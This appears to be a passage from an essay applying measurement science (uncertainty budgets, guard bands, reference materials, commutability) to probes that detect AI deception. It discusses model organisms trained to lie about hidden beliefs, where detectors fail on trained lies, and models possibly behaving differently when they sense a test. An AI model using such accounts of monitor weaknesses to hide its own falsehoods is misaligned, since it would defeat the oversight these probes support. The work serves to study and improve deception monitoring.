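Even a fixed instrument can give different readings if the underlying computation changes. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can affect the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The number of requests that a provider batches together can change the order of addition. The resulting differences are tiny but can change which token the model picks.

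*Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) tested how much this affects language models that act as judges. Zhu and Zhang sent identical requests, a day apart, to rank ten candidate solutions. They required an agreement of 0.99 between the two rankings but got 0.78. Agreement was about the same when they repeated the requests on the same day, so an overnight update was not the cause. Four providers had median agreements between 0.74 and 0.88, and nothing in the information returned with the answers predicted which would be more consistent. Running the model on their own servers, with software designed to make results independent of the batch, helped only when traffic was light. Heavy traffic raised disagreement more than eightfold.

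Zhu and Zhang acknowledge that the task exaggerates the problem, because many of the candidates were almost equally good and a tiny change could reorder them. They measured only outputs and make no claim about activations. A probe that reads a fixed text would probably be affected much less. Its score might move in the third or fourth decimal place, which matters only for a reply very close to the threshold. But if the model has to write its reply again, one different token can change everything after it, and the probe then reads a different text. Laboratories comparing probes should therefore exchange complete transcripts, run them through the same weights, and test separately how much new replies vary.

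### How far apart two laboratories may be

For metrics that are numbers, ISO 5725, the international standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, provides a way to express all this. Several laboratories measure the same thing by the same method, each of them several times. The organiser then separates two kinds of variation:

$$s_R^2=s_r^2+s_L^2$$

The repeatability standard deviation $s_r$ describes the scatter within one laboratory, $s_L$ describes the differences between laboratories, and the reproducibility standard deviation $s_R$ covers both. To find $s_L^2$, the organiser subtracts $s_r^2/n$ from the variance of the laboratories' averages, where $n$ is the number of measurements in each average. If each laboratory measures four times, $s_r$ is 0.01 and the averages have a variance of 0.000425, then $s_L^2=0.000425-0.000025=0.0004$, so $s_L$ is 0.02.

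In that case, $s_R=\sqrt{0.01^2+0.02^2}\approx 0.022$. The difference between single results from two laboratories has a standard deviation $\sqrt2$ times as large, and about 95% of such differences lie within 1.96 standard deviations of zero. Two laboratories may therefore differ by up to $1.96\times\sqrt2\times0.022\approx0.06$, or 6 percentage points, without disagreeing. If one reports that its probe catches 90% of known false reasons and the other reports 85%, the difference needs no explanation, though a gap of 10 points would.

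The same spread would make a limit on flagged reasons unworkable. A difference of 0.06 is six percentage points, so one laboratory could report 1% for the recruitment tool and another 7%, even if neither had made a mistake. A regulator would need to know $s_R$ for the flag rate before setting a limit of 1%, and $s_R$ would probably need to be far below one percentage point.

To apply the formula to a probe, the organiser has to decide what counts as repeating the measurement. Rerunning the probe on stored activations is not enough, because $s_r$ would always be zero. Retraining it with a new seed, or having the model write new replies, would be more informative. The organiser also has to decide what to send to the laboratories. If they all receive the finished probe, $s_L$ reflects only differences in computing and handling. If they receive written instructions, $s_L$ also reflects their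 choices of data, layer and settings. The formula does not apply to statements such as "early layers, distributed", for which a flip rate serves a similar purpose.

No one seems to have published a comparison of different analysts' results for an internal metric. Mahale's study comes closest, but a single researcher ran every specification, and the grid gives each option equal weight, whereas real laboratories might favour a few popular ones. Other fields have compared human analysts. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) cites a study in which 73 teams analysed the same question about immigration policy and reached substantially different estimates. A similar project in finance, with 164 teams, took about 27 person-years of work, according to *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026).

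Using AI agents could make a first attempt much cheaper. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, agents that tested the same hypothesis on the same data often reached opposite conclusions, and changing the model or the persona in the prompt changed what they found. A standards body could give a few hundred agents the same open-weight model and the same recipe for a deception probe, then calculate $s_R$ from the results. The agents might share habits that people in separate laboratories don't, so the spread among laboratories could be larger.

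## Putting a stated uncertainty on an internal measurement

Suppose the recruitment company tests its probe on 500 written reasons known to be false, and the probe catches 470 of them, a recall of 0.94. A second laboratory might get 0.91 or 0.96, and variation between analysts is only one possible cause of the difference. An assessor comparing the result with a requirement needs a single uncertainty figure that accounts for all the known causes.

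Metrologists once had a similar problem. In the late 1970s, 21 national laboratories answered a questionnaire on uncertainty. Almost all of them wanted a common procedure, but they disagreed on what it should be. This eventually led to the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement (GUM). Its current text, JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), is a lightly corrected version of the 1995 edition.

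### From readings to an interval

The GUM starts with a measurement model, an equation that links the measurand $Y$ to everything the result depends on:

$$Y=f(X_1,X_2,\dots,X_N)$$

Some inputs are readings, and others are corrections. In one of the guide's examples, a technician measures a voltage several times and gets an average of 0.928571 V, with a standard uncertainty (an uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation) of 12 µV. The voltmeter may also be slightly off, so the model adds a correction to the average. The best estimate of this correction is zero, but the correction still has an uncertainty.

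The 12 µV is a Type A component because it comes from repeated readings. If $n$ independent readings have a standard deviation $s$, the standard uncertainty of their average is $s/\sqrt n$. The correction is a Type B component because it comes from other information, here a manufacturer's specification that limits the error to 15 µV in either direction. The technician has no reason to think any value within those limits is more likely than another, and so assumes a flat distribution. Its standard deviation is its half-width divided by $\sqrt3$, which gives 8.7 µV.

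JCGM points out that Type B can be as reliable as Type A. Type A relies on a standard deviation calculated from repeated readings, which is itself uncertain by about 24% with ten readings and about 10% with 50.

If the inputs are independent, their uncertainties combine as

$$u_c^2(y)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2u^2(x_i)$$

Each derivative, called a sensitivity coefficient, is the rate at which the result changes with one input. For the voltmeter, both coefficients are 1, so the combined standard uncertainty is $\sqrt{12^2+8.7^2}\approx 15$ µV. Multiplying it by a coverage factor $k$ gives the expanded uncertainty $U$. With $k=2$, the interval $y\pm U$ has a level of confidence of about 95%, as long as the distribution is roughly normal and the estimates are based on enough data. The technician would report the voltage with an expanded uncertainty of 30 µV.

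### What can move a probe's recall

At least seven things could change the company's figure of 0.94. AI researchers often calculate error bars with a bootstrap over the test items. The last column shows how much of each thing's effect those error bars would include.

| Source | How to evaluate it | In a bootstrap over test items? |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | Redraw the 500 cases | Yes |
| Retraining | Train the probe again with new seeds and new samples of training data | No |
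| Label error | Have experts relabel a sample | Hardly, because redrawn cases keep their wrong labels |
| Prompt wording | Ask equivalent follow-up questions | No |
| Layer choice | Refit the probe on other layers | No |
| Numerical variation | Repeat the run on other hardware and with other batch sizes | No |
| Shift from test to use | Collect and label cases from real use | No |

A bootstrap therefore estimates only how much the recall of this probe, with this prompt and these labels, would vary if somebody drew another 500 cases from the same source. The resulting interval is similar to the one for generalized accuracy in AI 800-3.

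Some published intervals cover more sources of variation. In its experiment on the amount of training data, *Telling FIBS* combines variation from resampling the agents' test runs with variation from training on different random samples of the data. Training on different samples captures part of the retraining component. The researchers resample whole runs instead of single steps, which matters because steps from the same run resemble one another. But an interval calculated with a fixed follow-up question doesn't measure how much the result depends on the choice of question.

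### A worked budget

An uncertainty budget lists the components, their sizes and how somebody arrived at them. The figures in this one are invented, except that the label component borrows an error rate from *Telling FIBS*. The model is

$$R=r+\delta_{\text{training}}+\delta_{\text{labels}}+\delta_{\text{wording}}+\delta_{\text{numerics}}$$

where $r$ is the observed recall of 0.94 and each $\delta$ is a correction with a best estimate of zero. All the sensitivity coefficients are 1. Layer choice has no term because the company's definition of the measurand names six layers. The shift from test to use has no term either, for a less comfortable reason: the company has no data on it.

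| Source | Evaluation | Standard uncertainty | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test items | Type A: $\sqrt{0.94\times0.06/500}$ | 0.0106 | 24% |
| Retraining | Type A: spread of ten retrained probes | 0.010 | 22% |
| Labels | Type B: limits of ±0.0074, divided by $\sqrt3$ | 0.0043 | 4% |
| Prompt wording | Type A: spread over ten equivalent questions | 0.015 | 49% |
| Numerics | Type A: spread over hardware and batch sizes | 0.002 | 1% |
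| Combined | Root of the sum of squares | 0.021 | 100% |

Doubling the combined standard uncertainty, without intermediate rounding, gives an expanded uncertainty of 0.043. The result is therefore 0.940 ± 0.043, whereas an interval based on the test items alone would be 0.940 ± 0.021.

The label component is based on the borrowed error rate of 0.74%, with a 95% interval of 0.57% to 0.99%. At that rate, about 3.7 of the company's 500 reasons labeled false would really be true. If the probe flagged none of those, its recall on the real falsehoods would be 470 out of 496.3, or 0.947. A similar number of the reasons labeled true might really be false. If the probe flagged none of those either, its recall would be 470 out of 503.7, or 0.933. Label errors could therefore move the result by about 0.7 percentage points either way, and without further information the company treats every value in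 that range as equally likely.

The company also has to avoid counting any source of uncertainty twice. It tested all ten retrained probes on the same 500 cases, so their spread reflects only retraining. If it had tested each probe on 500 new cases, the spread would also have included variation between test items, and adding a separate line for items would have made the total too large. Similarly, a reproducibility standard deviation from a comparison of laboratories already includes retraining and many other sources of variation, so adding separate lines for those would count them twice.

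An uncertainty budget also shows where more work would help. Prompt wording accounts for about half the variance, so testing ten times as many cases would reduce the expanded uncertainty only from 0.043 to 0.038, and it would require finding 4,500 more false reasons. Writing four more questions would take much less work and help more. If the company reported the average recall over five equivalent questions, the wording component would fall to about 0.007 and the expanded uncertainty to 0.033.

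### Does 0.94 meet a requirement of 0.90?

JCGM 106, a companion guide to the GUM, covers what to do with an uncertainty after calculating it, which the GUM does not. Legal metrologists know it as OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012). It separates the tolerance limit, which applies to the true value, from the acceptance limit, which applies to the measured value. The gap between them is called a guard band. A common choice is to make the guard band as wide as the expanded uncertainty, $U$. If a standard requires a recall of at least 0.90, a product then passes only if its measured recall is at least $0.90 + U$.

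With the full uncertainty budget, the acceptance limit is $0.90+0.043=0.943$, so the probe narrowly fails. If the budget counted only the uncertainty from the test items, the limit would be $0.90+0.021=0.921$ and the same probe would pass comfortably. A company that reports only a bootstrap interval therefore faces a lower limit than one that investigates its probe thoroughly, unless the standard lists the components that every budget must include.

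The failure also depends on the decision rule. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, the probability that the recall really is at least 0.90 is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.94-0.90}{0.0215}\right)\approx 0.97$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A guard band of width $U$ requires about 97.7%, so the probe misses by less than one percentage point of probability. A rule that required 95% would set the limit at 0.935, and the probe would pass. It would also pass under "simple acceptance", where any measured value of 0.90 or more is enough and the two sides share the risk of a wrong decision.

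Simple acceptance still takes uncertainty into account. For measuring instruments, OIML describes a version in which the expanded uncertainty of the test may be no more than a third of the largest error allowed. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), guidance from Britain's accreditation body, says that laboratories must take uncertainty into account either directly or indirectly. A guard band does so directly, and a cap on uncertainty presumably does so indirectly. Recall has no obvious equivalent of the largest allowed error. If a regulator used the distance from 0.90 to a perfect 1, the cap would be a third of that, or 0.033, and the company's uncertainty of 0.043 would be too large for simple acceptance.

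A guard band that makes the test stricter protects the public, but it also fails more probes that meet the requirement. A probe with a true recall of 0.94 would fail the guarded test about 55% of the time, and a probe would need a true recall of about 0.978 to pass 95% of the time. A guard band on the other side of the limit protects the provider and shifts the risk to the public. Under this rule, called guarded rejection, an authority rejects a product only when the measured value is worse than the requirement by more than $U$, which here means below 0.857.

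If the measured recall is between 0.857 and 0.943, neither the company nor an authority can show whether the probe meets the requirement. Whichever of them has the burden of proof loses, and under a cited harmonised standard that would be the authority. A standard that sets a minimum recall should therefore also specify the decision rule, because otherwise the laboratory has to make a policy decision. OIML treats the choice of limits as a business or policy decision that depends on the consequences of being wrong.

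### How firm is the verdict?

Small revisions to the uncertainty budget can change a result this close to the limit. The company estimated the wording component of 0.015 from only ten questions, so that figure is uncertain by about 24%. If the true value were 24% lower, at 0.0114, the acceptance limit would fall to 0.938 and the probe would pass.

A correction for label error might have the same effect. JCGM wants laboratories to correct for known biases instead of widening the uncertainty to cover them, and wrong labels probably do bias recall downwards. If 0.74% of the supposed falsehoods are really true reasons, and the probe flags only 3% of true reasons, then the recall on real falsehoods is

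$$\frac{0.94-0.0074\times0.03}{1-0.0074}\approx 0.947$$

That is above 0.943, but the calculation assumes that the mislabelled reasons are ordinary true ones, when they are more likely to be borderline cases. If the same AI judge also labelled the training data, the probe may have learned to repeat the judge's mistakes. An assessor should accept the correction only after someone has checked it by relabelling the cases.

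Changing the definition of the measurand has a larger effect. If the standard named one published probe and one follow-up question, retraining and wording would no longer be sources of uncertainty. The remaining components would combine to 0.0116, the acceptance limit would be 0.923, and the probe would pass. The GUM gives an electrical example of the same effect. A laboratory can state the voltage of a reference device relative to an internationally agreed constant, with a relative uncertainty of 2 parts in 100 million. If it states the same voltage in volts, the uncertainty is 20 times as large, because the laboratory must then include the constant's own uncertainty in volts.

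Both statements are correct, but they support different claims. The smaller uncertainty would tell an assessor how well this particular probe works. It would not tell them whether another probe built to the same recipe would do as well, which matters if each provider has to build its own. Neither figure should appear without a description of what it covers. Following JCGM's advice on reporting, the company might write:

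> Recall on false reasons is 0.940 ± 0.043 (expanded uncertainty, k = 2, level of confidence about 95%). The measurand is the recall of a probe built by the stated recipe, at six stated layers, with a follow-up question of the stated kind. The uncertainty accounts for test items, retraining, labels, wording and numerics, but not for differences between the test cases and applications in real use.

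The technical file would also need the list of components and the data behind each. The guide suggests that laboratories check whether someone could update the result later if new information became available, which would not be possible if the file gave only "94%".

### Correlated sources

The formula for independent inputs gives the wrong answer when two inputs share a cause. The GUM illustrates this with ten resistors of 1,000 Ω each, all calibrated against the same standard resistor, whose uncertainty is 0.1 Ω. Connected in series, they have a total resistance of 10,000 Ω. Treating their errors as independent gives an uncertainty of 0.32 Ω. But if the standard is off, all ten are off in the same direction, so the correct figure is 1 Ω.

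A company that tests its probe on ten sets of 500 cases, all labelled by the same AI judge, is in the same position. The uncertainty component for test items falls from 0.0106 to 0.0034, but the component for labels stays at 0.0043 because the judge makes the same kinds of mistake in every set.

Test items can be correlated too. Suppose the 500 false reasons come from 50 job advertisements, ten from each, and results for the same advertisement have a correlation of 0.2. The correlation multiplies the variance from test items by $1+9\times0.2=2.8$. The test-item component of the uncertainty grows to 0.018, the expanded uncertainty to 0.052 and the acceptance limit to 0.952.

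The GUM's formula for correlated inputs adds a term $2r_{ij}u_iu_j$ to the combined variance for each pair when the sensitivity coefficients are 1, but the correlation $r_{ij}$ is hard to determine. JCGM recommends varying the inputs in an experiment where feasible and otherwise relying on experience, which hardly exists yet for probes. Sources of uncertainty can also interact. For example, a retrained probe may be sensitive to different wordings than the original was, and varying one source at a time won't reveal this.

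According to the guide, a laboratory could evaluate uncertainty statistically if it varied everything the result depends on, but limited time and resources usually rule this out. Varying everything is more practical with small probes than with voltmeters, because small probes take little time and compute to train and run. The company could test all ten retrained probes with all ten questions on several machines and measure the total spread directly, including any interactions among probes, questions and machines.

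### Scores that only rank

The budget above is for a recall, which is a share of cases and so behaves like an ordinary quantity. A probe's score for a single reason is harder to handle because it may show only which of two reasons is more suspicious. If so, the score is ordinal, and its averages and standard deviations depend on an arbitrary choice of scale.

For example, suppose we apply two retrained probes to the same written reason and get values of 0 and 4 for $w\cdot h+b$. The logistic function turns these into scores of 0.50 and 0.98, which average 0.74. Averaging the values before applying the function gives 2, which becomes a score of 0.88. Neither calculation is wrong, but with a threshold of 0.8, only the second flags the reason.

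Hardness, like a probe score, may only rank the things measured, yet the GUM includes a worked example of stating its uncertainty. Metrologists can do this because everyone has agreed on the hardness scale. Until probe users agree on a scale too, it seems safer to state uncertainties for shares, such as recall, the false-positive rate or the share of reasons flagged, and to describe a single score by how often retrained probes put it on the same side of the threshold.

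The formula can give impossible intervals for shares near 0 or 1. For example, a recall of 0.99 with an expanded uncertainty of 0.043 would give an interval that ends at 1.033. A supplement to the GUM, listed in *JCGM Publications* from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), covers such cases. It replaces the formula with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws values for every input and records the spread of the results. The simulation can keep every recall between 0 and 1, but it needs the same information about each component as the formula does.

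### Situations nobody has tested

The shift from test to use is the most serious gap in the uncertainty budget. The GUM lists samples that don't represent the measurand as a possible source of uncertainty, but it also states that an unrecognised effect "cannot be taken into account" in the uncertainty, even though it contributes to the error. The guide was written with effects in mind that a careful laboratory would usually find. With a language model, nobody can list in advance how real applications will differ from test cases, and the model may behave differently because it detects that it is being tested.

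The company could try a Type B estimate. Suppose its experts judge that the recall in real use might differ from the test result by up to 0.10 in either direction. Dividing by $\sqrt3$ gives a standard uncertainty of 0.058, far larger than everything else in the budget. The expanded uncertainty rises to 0.123 and the acceptance limit to 1.023, so even a probe with perfect recall on the test would fail.

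The guess of 0.10 is not especially pessimistic. In *Telling FIBS*, the recall of one type of probe differed by 44 percentage points between two large agents, about ten times the company's expanded uncertainty. That difference comes from switching models, which a provider would know about, but a provider might not notice a change in the kinds of people who apply for jobs.

Limiting the scope of a claim is more honest than guessing at its uncertainty. Instrument makers state the temperatures and ranges within which their specifications hold, and a thermometer certified up to 50°C has no stated uncertainty at 80°C. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) compares a medical AI system's safe zone of operation to an instrument's measurement range and operating limits. The company could likewise restrict its result to Spanish-language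 applications for office jobs in Spain and to a stated version of the model.

The comparison is imperfect because a thermometer's user can tell when the room is above 50°C, but an employer may not be able to tell when an application falls outside the range of the test. The company would have to keep sampling reasons from real use, have people investigate them, and recalculate the recall. This would supply the missing line in the budget, but only for shifts that had already happened. The sample would also have to include reasons the probe had not flagged, or the company would never find the falsehoods the probe missed.

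### The European project that did not get funded

Europe's metrology institutes planned to extend the GUM to AI. Through a research partnership run by their association, EURAMET, groups of institutes were invited to bid for a topic called *Metrological foundations for benchmarking the performance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Bidders were to develop a common way to assess the uncertainty of an AI system's output, covering uncertainty from both the model and the data. They were also to try the method on at least three uses, such as calculating radiotherapy doses, and to write guidelines and open-source software that would prepare for the later extension.

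Two of the project's other objectives were even closer to internal metrics. One was to develop quantitative metrics for explainability, accuracy and robustness, and the other a general method for assessing the risk of wrong decisions in conformity assessment. JTC 21, the committee that drafts the AI Act's standards, was among the intended users. The project was to last up to three years and receive at most €2.6 million from the EU.

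It did not go ahead. EURAMET's *Selected Research Topics (SRTs) for Metrology Partnership Call 2025 Regulation* marks the topic "Not Funded". Another topic is marked "No bid", so at least one group evidently applied for this one. Half of the 18 topics in the same part of the call were funded. Across the whole call, three topics had AI or machine learning in their titles, and none was funded. The list gives no reasons, so a weak proposal or strong competition could explain the result as easily as a lack of interest in AI.

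The topic's text is still online and reads much like a project description, so a provider or a standards committee could easily cite it as evidence that official guidance on AI uncertainty is coming. The text also refers to "requirements from the EU AI Act to develop a metrology basis" for measuring AI performance, which is stronger than the wording of Article 15(2).

Some work continues on a smaller scale. Vinnova's *Metrologically based methods and tools* (2026) describes a grant of 245,000 Swedish kronor from Sweden's innovation agency to RISE, a research institute. The grant paid only for preparing a new bid to EURAMET between May and September 2026. The bid centres on item response theory, the family of exam-scoring models that includes the equation in AI 800-3. EURAMET also planned an online workshop for the autumn on the science needed for AI assessment, to inform its 2027 call for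 research to support future standards.

EURAMET's institutes have had more success with a narrower subject, AI that detects disease in medical images. *Developing a metrological framework for assessment of image-based Artificial Intelligence systems* describes their project, which involves institutes from Czechia, Denmark, Italy and several other countries. A tissue sample can often confirm whether an image shows cancer, so the labels have a firmer basis than labels for what a language model believes.

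Explainability may be the hardest of the cancelled project's objectives. In *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a report from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, Adel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) find that ways of assessing explainability are not yet widely accepted. In their example, two clinicians receive the same explanation, and one considers it sound while the other considers it unacceptable. An uncertainty budget could include the spread between clinicians' judgments, but only if someone first decided that both were judging the same quantity.

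## Linking an internal measurement to a shared reference

Two laboratories' results are comparable only if both relate to the same reference, as two shops' scales relate to the kilogram. Even a complete uncertainty budget doesn't provide that link. The recruitment company measured its recall of 0.94 using its own probe, test cases and labels. If a second laboratory reports 0.80 for the same tool, nobody can tell without a shared reference whether its probe is worse or its cases may be harder.

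A probe score has no physical unit, so its reference would have to be an agreed procedure or a measurement standard. The metrology vocabulary allows both, and metalworkers and medical laboratories have relied on such references for decades.

### Anchors without a unit

Two hardness testers built to the same specification can give different readings because one has a worn tip or a slightly wrong load. Users check for this with reference blocks, pieces of metal of very uniform hardness. A national institute follows the defined procedure as exactly as it can on its best machine and compares its results with those of other institutes. Calibration laboratories check their machines against blocks measured at the institute, then certify more blocks for factories. If a block certified at 60.0 reads 60.8 on a factory's tester, the tester reads 0.8 too high at that level. The method works because the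 block responds to the tip the same way the factory's own steel does.

Medical laboratories follow ISO 17511, a standard on the traceability of test results. *Recommendations for assessing commutability of a replacement batch of a secondary calibrator* describes the standard's calibration hierarchy as an unbroken chain of value assignments, from patients' results up to "the highest available component". For many proteins and hormones, no reference method exists, so the standard accepts weaker references, such as a calibrator whose value experts have fixed by international agreement, or an agreed protocol for making the results of different tests agree. The weakest is the manufacturer's own calibrator.

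*Variation in the Measurement of Anti-Müllerian Hormone* describes tests at that bottom level. Fertility doctors use this hormone to estimate a patient's remaining egg supply, but results differ between brands, partly because manufacturers calibrated their tests with proprietary materials instead of a common standard. Probes are at about the same stage, since each research team has its own training set and threshold.

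A shared reference material can make different tests agree much more closely. The World Health Organization (WHO) supplies one for soluble transferrin receptor, a protein that doctors measure to detect iron deficiency. In *Assessment of WHO 07/202 reference material and human serum pools for commutability*, manufacturers recalibrated their tests with it, and the variation between tests on individual patients' samples fell from 1.6–8.1 mg/L to 0.5–2.0 mg/L.

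Recalibrating two tests against a shared reference can increase or reduce the agreement between their results. *The feasibility of harmonizing gluten ELISA measurements* reports both effects in food tests for gluten that were recalibrated against one material. Agreement rose from 0% to 78% for two tests whose results already correlated closely ($r=0.96$), but fell from 78% to 28% for two that correlated weakly ($r=0.55$). A shared reference can correct a difference in scale between two tests, but not a difference in what they respond to. Two laboratories should therefore check that their deception probes rank the same real transcripts in roughly the same order before recalibrating them against a shared dataset.

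### A possible chain for a probe

A chain for an internal metric would need reference models, the counterpart of reference blocks. The best candidates come from Britain's AI Security Institute, where Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 model organisms with hidden beliefs and released them. With those included, every link in the chain exists in some form:

| Link | What exists today | Uncertainty that enters | Where the chain breaks |
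|---|---|---|---|
| Written definition | The "knowing falsehood" of *Telling FIBS* | Borderline cases | No standards body has adopted it |
| Reference dataset | FIBS, which is public | Wrong labels | AI models checked the labels |
| Reference models | The 13 model organisms | Whether each model holds the belief it denies | Trained lies may differ from natural ones |
| Reference procedure | Published recipes and code | Seeds, settings, coding errors | Nobody has certified a value |
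| Working probe | One probe for each model | Retraining, question wording | Models share no coordinates |
| Result on the tested model | A recall or a flag rate | Sampling, shift from test to use | An update can void it |

A reference laboratory would apply the agreed recipe to one of the organisms and publish the result, for example a recall of 0.95 ± 0.02 with 1% false positives. A testing laboratory would then apply the same recipe to the same organism. A recall of 0.94 would suggest that the laboratory can follow the recipe, while 0.75 would suggest a fault in its set-up. The testing laboratory would then build a probe for the recruitment tool's model and report that probe's result.

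Such a check would catch mistakes like the one Cooney and colleagues found in the released threshold code for Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' deception probes. The published detection rate was at least 96% at a 1% false-positive rate, and it fell to 73.2% after correction. An uncertainty budget would not include an error like this, because it covers only recognised effects.

However, the laboratory has to build one probe for the organism and another for the tool, so the comparison tests its skill at building probes rather than the probe that produces the final result. The reference dataset partly solves this problem, because any language model can process its transcripts. The laboratory could keep 1,000 transcripts out of training, run them through the tool's own model and count the mistakes the tool's probe makes. This works for contextual falsehoods but not for introspective ones, whose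 labels depend on the model being tested.

FIBS would also need minor fixes before a standard could name it. Two of its small sources have no published licence, and the researchers rely on academic fair use for them. A standards body might have to replace those transcripts, and would then have to show that probes score the same on the new version as on the old, as a maker of medical calibrators does for a new batch.

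### Labels from another AI model

Checking one AI model's labels against another's is like calibrating a shop's scale against the scale next door. Agreement is reassuring, but both could be wrong in the same way. *Telling FIBS* reports in its appendices a check of some of Claude Haiku 5.5's labels for the agent tests, on steps chosen because another labelling had disagreed. For 40 such steps from BashArena, Claude Opus 5.5 read the full transcript and the agent's reasoning, and its verdict matched Haiku's original label in only 13 cases. When Haiku answered the identical request again, its new label matched Opus's verdict in 18.

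These were the hardest cases, so the overall error rate is much lower. The written rules caused a more instructive error. Haiku marked at least one step as sabotage in 7% to 24% of the honest BashArena runs, depending on the agent. Almost all of these steps involved the firewall, because the rules counted removing any blocking rule as an attack, even when the assigned task required it. Other AI judges reproduced these labels at least 95% of the time. Their agreement showed only that they were applying the same faulty rule, so a laboratory that estimated label uncertainty from their disagreements would have missed the problem.

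Labels about what a model believes are harder to check than a rule about firewalls, which people can correct. Denamganaï argues that anyone who labels a description of an activation as true or false has either solved the problem of finding out what a model knows or assumed that the problem doesn't exist. He separates claims about the conversation, claims about the content of the activations, and claims about the model's processing, such as what it plans. Without access to the model's hidden knowledge, an observer can check only the claims about the conversation. A reference dataset could start with those claims, because a person can confirm their labels from the text.

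The organisms needed a different check, so Cooney and colleagues looked for the hidden belief in the models' written reasoning, then tested whether it influenced tasks outside the training data. One organism was trained to believe that its user is a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb form reveals the speaker's gender, it used the feminine form. Across such tests, the organisms built on the older of two base models acted on the trained gender in 60% of cases on average, and those built on the newer one in 78%. These figures are supporting evidence and not a certified purity, because even a model that fully held the belief wouldn't reach 100% when many of the tasks can be done without it.

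Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a circularity. To prove that a model believes the opposite of what it says, researchers have to detect the lie in at least one setting. A collection of verified organisms therefore leaves out lies that nobody can detect in any setting, so a probe's recall on the collection may be higher than its recall on lies in general.

### Lies made in a laboratory

A reference material is useful only if it behaves like the real samples, a property metrologists call commutability. Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025) explain in *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration* that if a reference material and an ordinary sample contain equal amounts of the measurand, they should give equal readings, whichever measuring system a laboratory uses. The researchers stress that a material is commutable only for particular pairs of procedures and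 may not be for others.

To test for it, a laboratory measures a range of real samples with both procedures, works out how the results relate, and checks whether the reference material follows the same relation. For example, suppose probe B catches about five percentage points fewer natural lies than probe A in every batch. If B catches 85% of an organism's lies and A catches 90%, the organism fits the pattern. If B catches only 50% and A catches 90%, it doesn't fit, and recalibrating on the organism would make the two probes disagree more about natural lies.

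Virologists have faced a similar problem. According to *Commutability of Cytomegalovirus WHO International Standard in Different Matrices*, it is hard to obtain enough patient material containing cytomegalovirus, so both the WHO standard and the commercial calibrators are made from virus grown in tissue culture. In whole blood, the standard shows a matrix effect, meaning the surrounding material changes the reading. International guidance requires commutability checks, but laboratories don't routinely do them.

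Model organisms are the tissue cultures of this field. Researchers make them because they have no supply of capable models that lie strategically of their own accord. Cooney and colleagues' results show how much the source of a lie can matter. They tested detectors on models that a prompt had told to lie and on the trained organisms, and reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed (0.5 is chance). These are the medians:

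| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the reply itself | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The probe on the reply looks slightly better than the follow-up probe on prompted lies but is clearly worse on trained lies. Prompted lies are therefore not commutable with trained ones for this pair of detectors, and a regulator who used prompted lies as the reference material would have approved the wrong probe. Much of the gap on trained lies comes from the thresholds, since both probes had an AUROC of 0.75 on those lies. The researchers had set each threshold to flag 1% of ordinary replies, and those thresholds didn't carry over equally well to trained lies.

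When the researchers used a prompt to produce the gender organisms' behaviour, the follow-up probe's balanced accuracy was 0.85, so its drop on the trained versions seems to come from the training and not from the subject of the lie. The larger FIBS probes later did well on most of these organisms, which is consistent with Linsinger and colleagues' point that commutability depends on the procedures as well as the material.

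Nobody yet knows whether trained lies are commutable with natural ones. The organisms learned from transcripts written by a prompted model, so they may still resemble prompted liars, and lying that emerged at another stage of training could look different inside the model. The politically sensitive answers in *Telling FIBS* are probably the closest equivalent to patients' samples, since the researchers didn't train the models to give them. Several laboratories could run their probes on those answers and on the organisms, then check whether the same relation between the probes' results holds for both. A good fit would be evidence about only one kind of natural falsehood.

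### Models with no common coordinates

Activation number 1,207 in one model does not correspond to activation number 1,207 in another. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reports that ordinary probes moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B performed at chance, even though the two models have the same number of layers and of activations per layer. The scales also differ. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) reports an average variance per activation, within groups of similar texts, of about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model. The usual answer is to train a new probe for every model, but then the chain linking the measurement to a shared reference contains a new instrument each time.

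Sadeghi and Becker tried translation instead. They ran neutral text through two models and fitted a matrix $M$ and an offset $c$ that predict model A's activations from model B's. Substituting the prediction into A's probe gives a probe for B:

$$w\cdot h_A+b\;\approx\; w\cdot(Mh_B+c)+b=(M^{\top}w)\cdot h_B+\text{constant}$$

The new weights are $M^{\top}w$, and computing them requires no labeled text for model B. Across three model families, the translated probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of B's own probes. If B's own probe had an AUROC of 0.90, a translated probe that kept 85% would have an AUROC of 0.84.

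Bakker and Louizos use a shared set of examples, called anchors, that every model reads. They describe each new text by the angle between its activations $u$ and those of each anchor, $v$:

$$s(u,v)=\arccos\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

In a toy model with two activations, a text at (3, 0) and an anchor at (0, 2) are 90° apart. Another model might place the same text at (0, 40) and the same anchor at (−10, 0). The coordinates differ, but the angle is still 90°. With 300 anchors, each text is represented by a list of 300 angles, whatever the size of the model, and one probe can use the lists from all the models.

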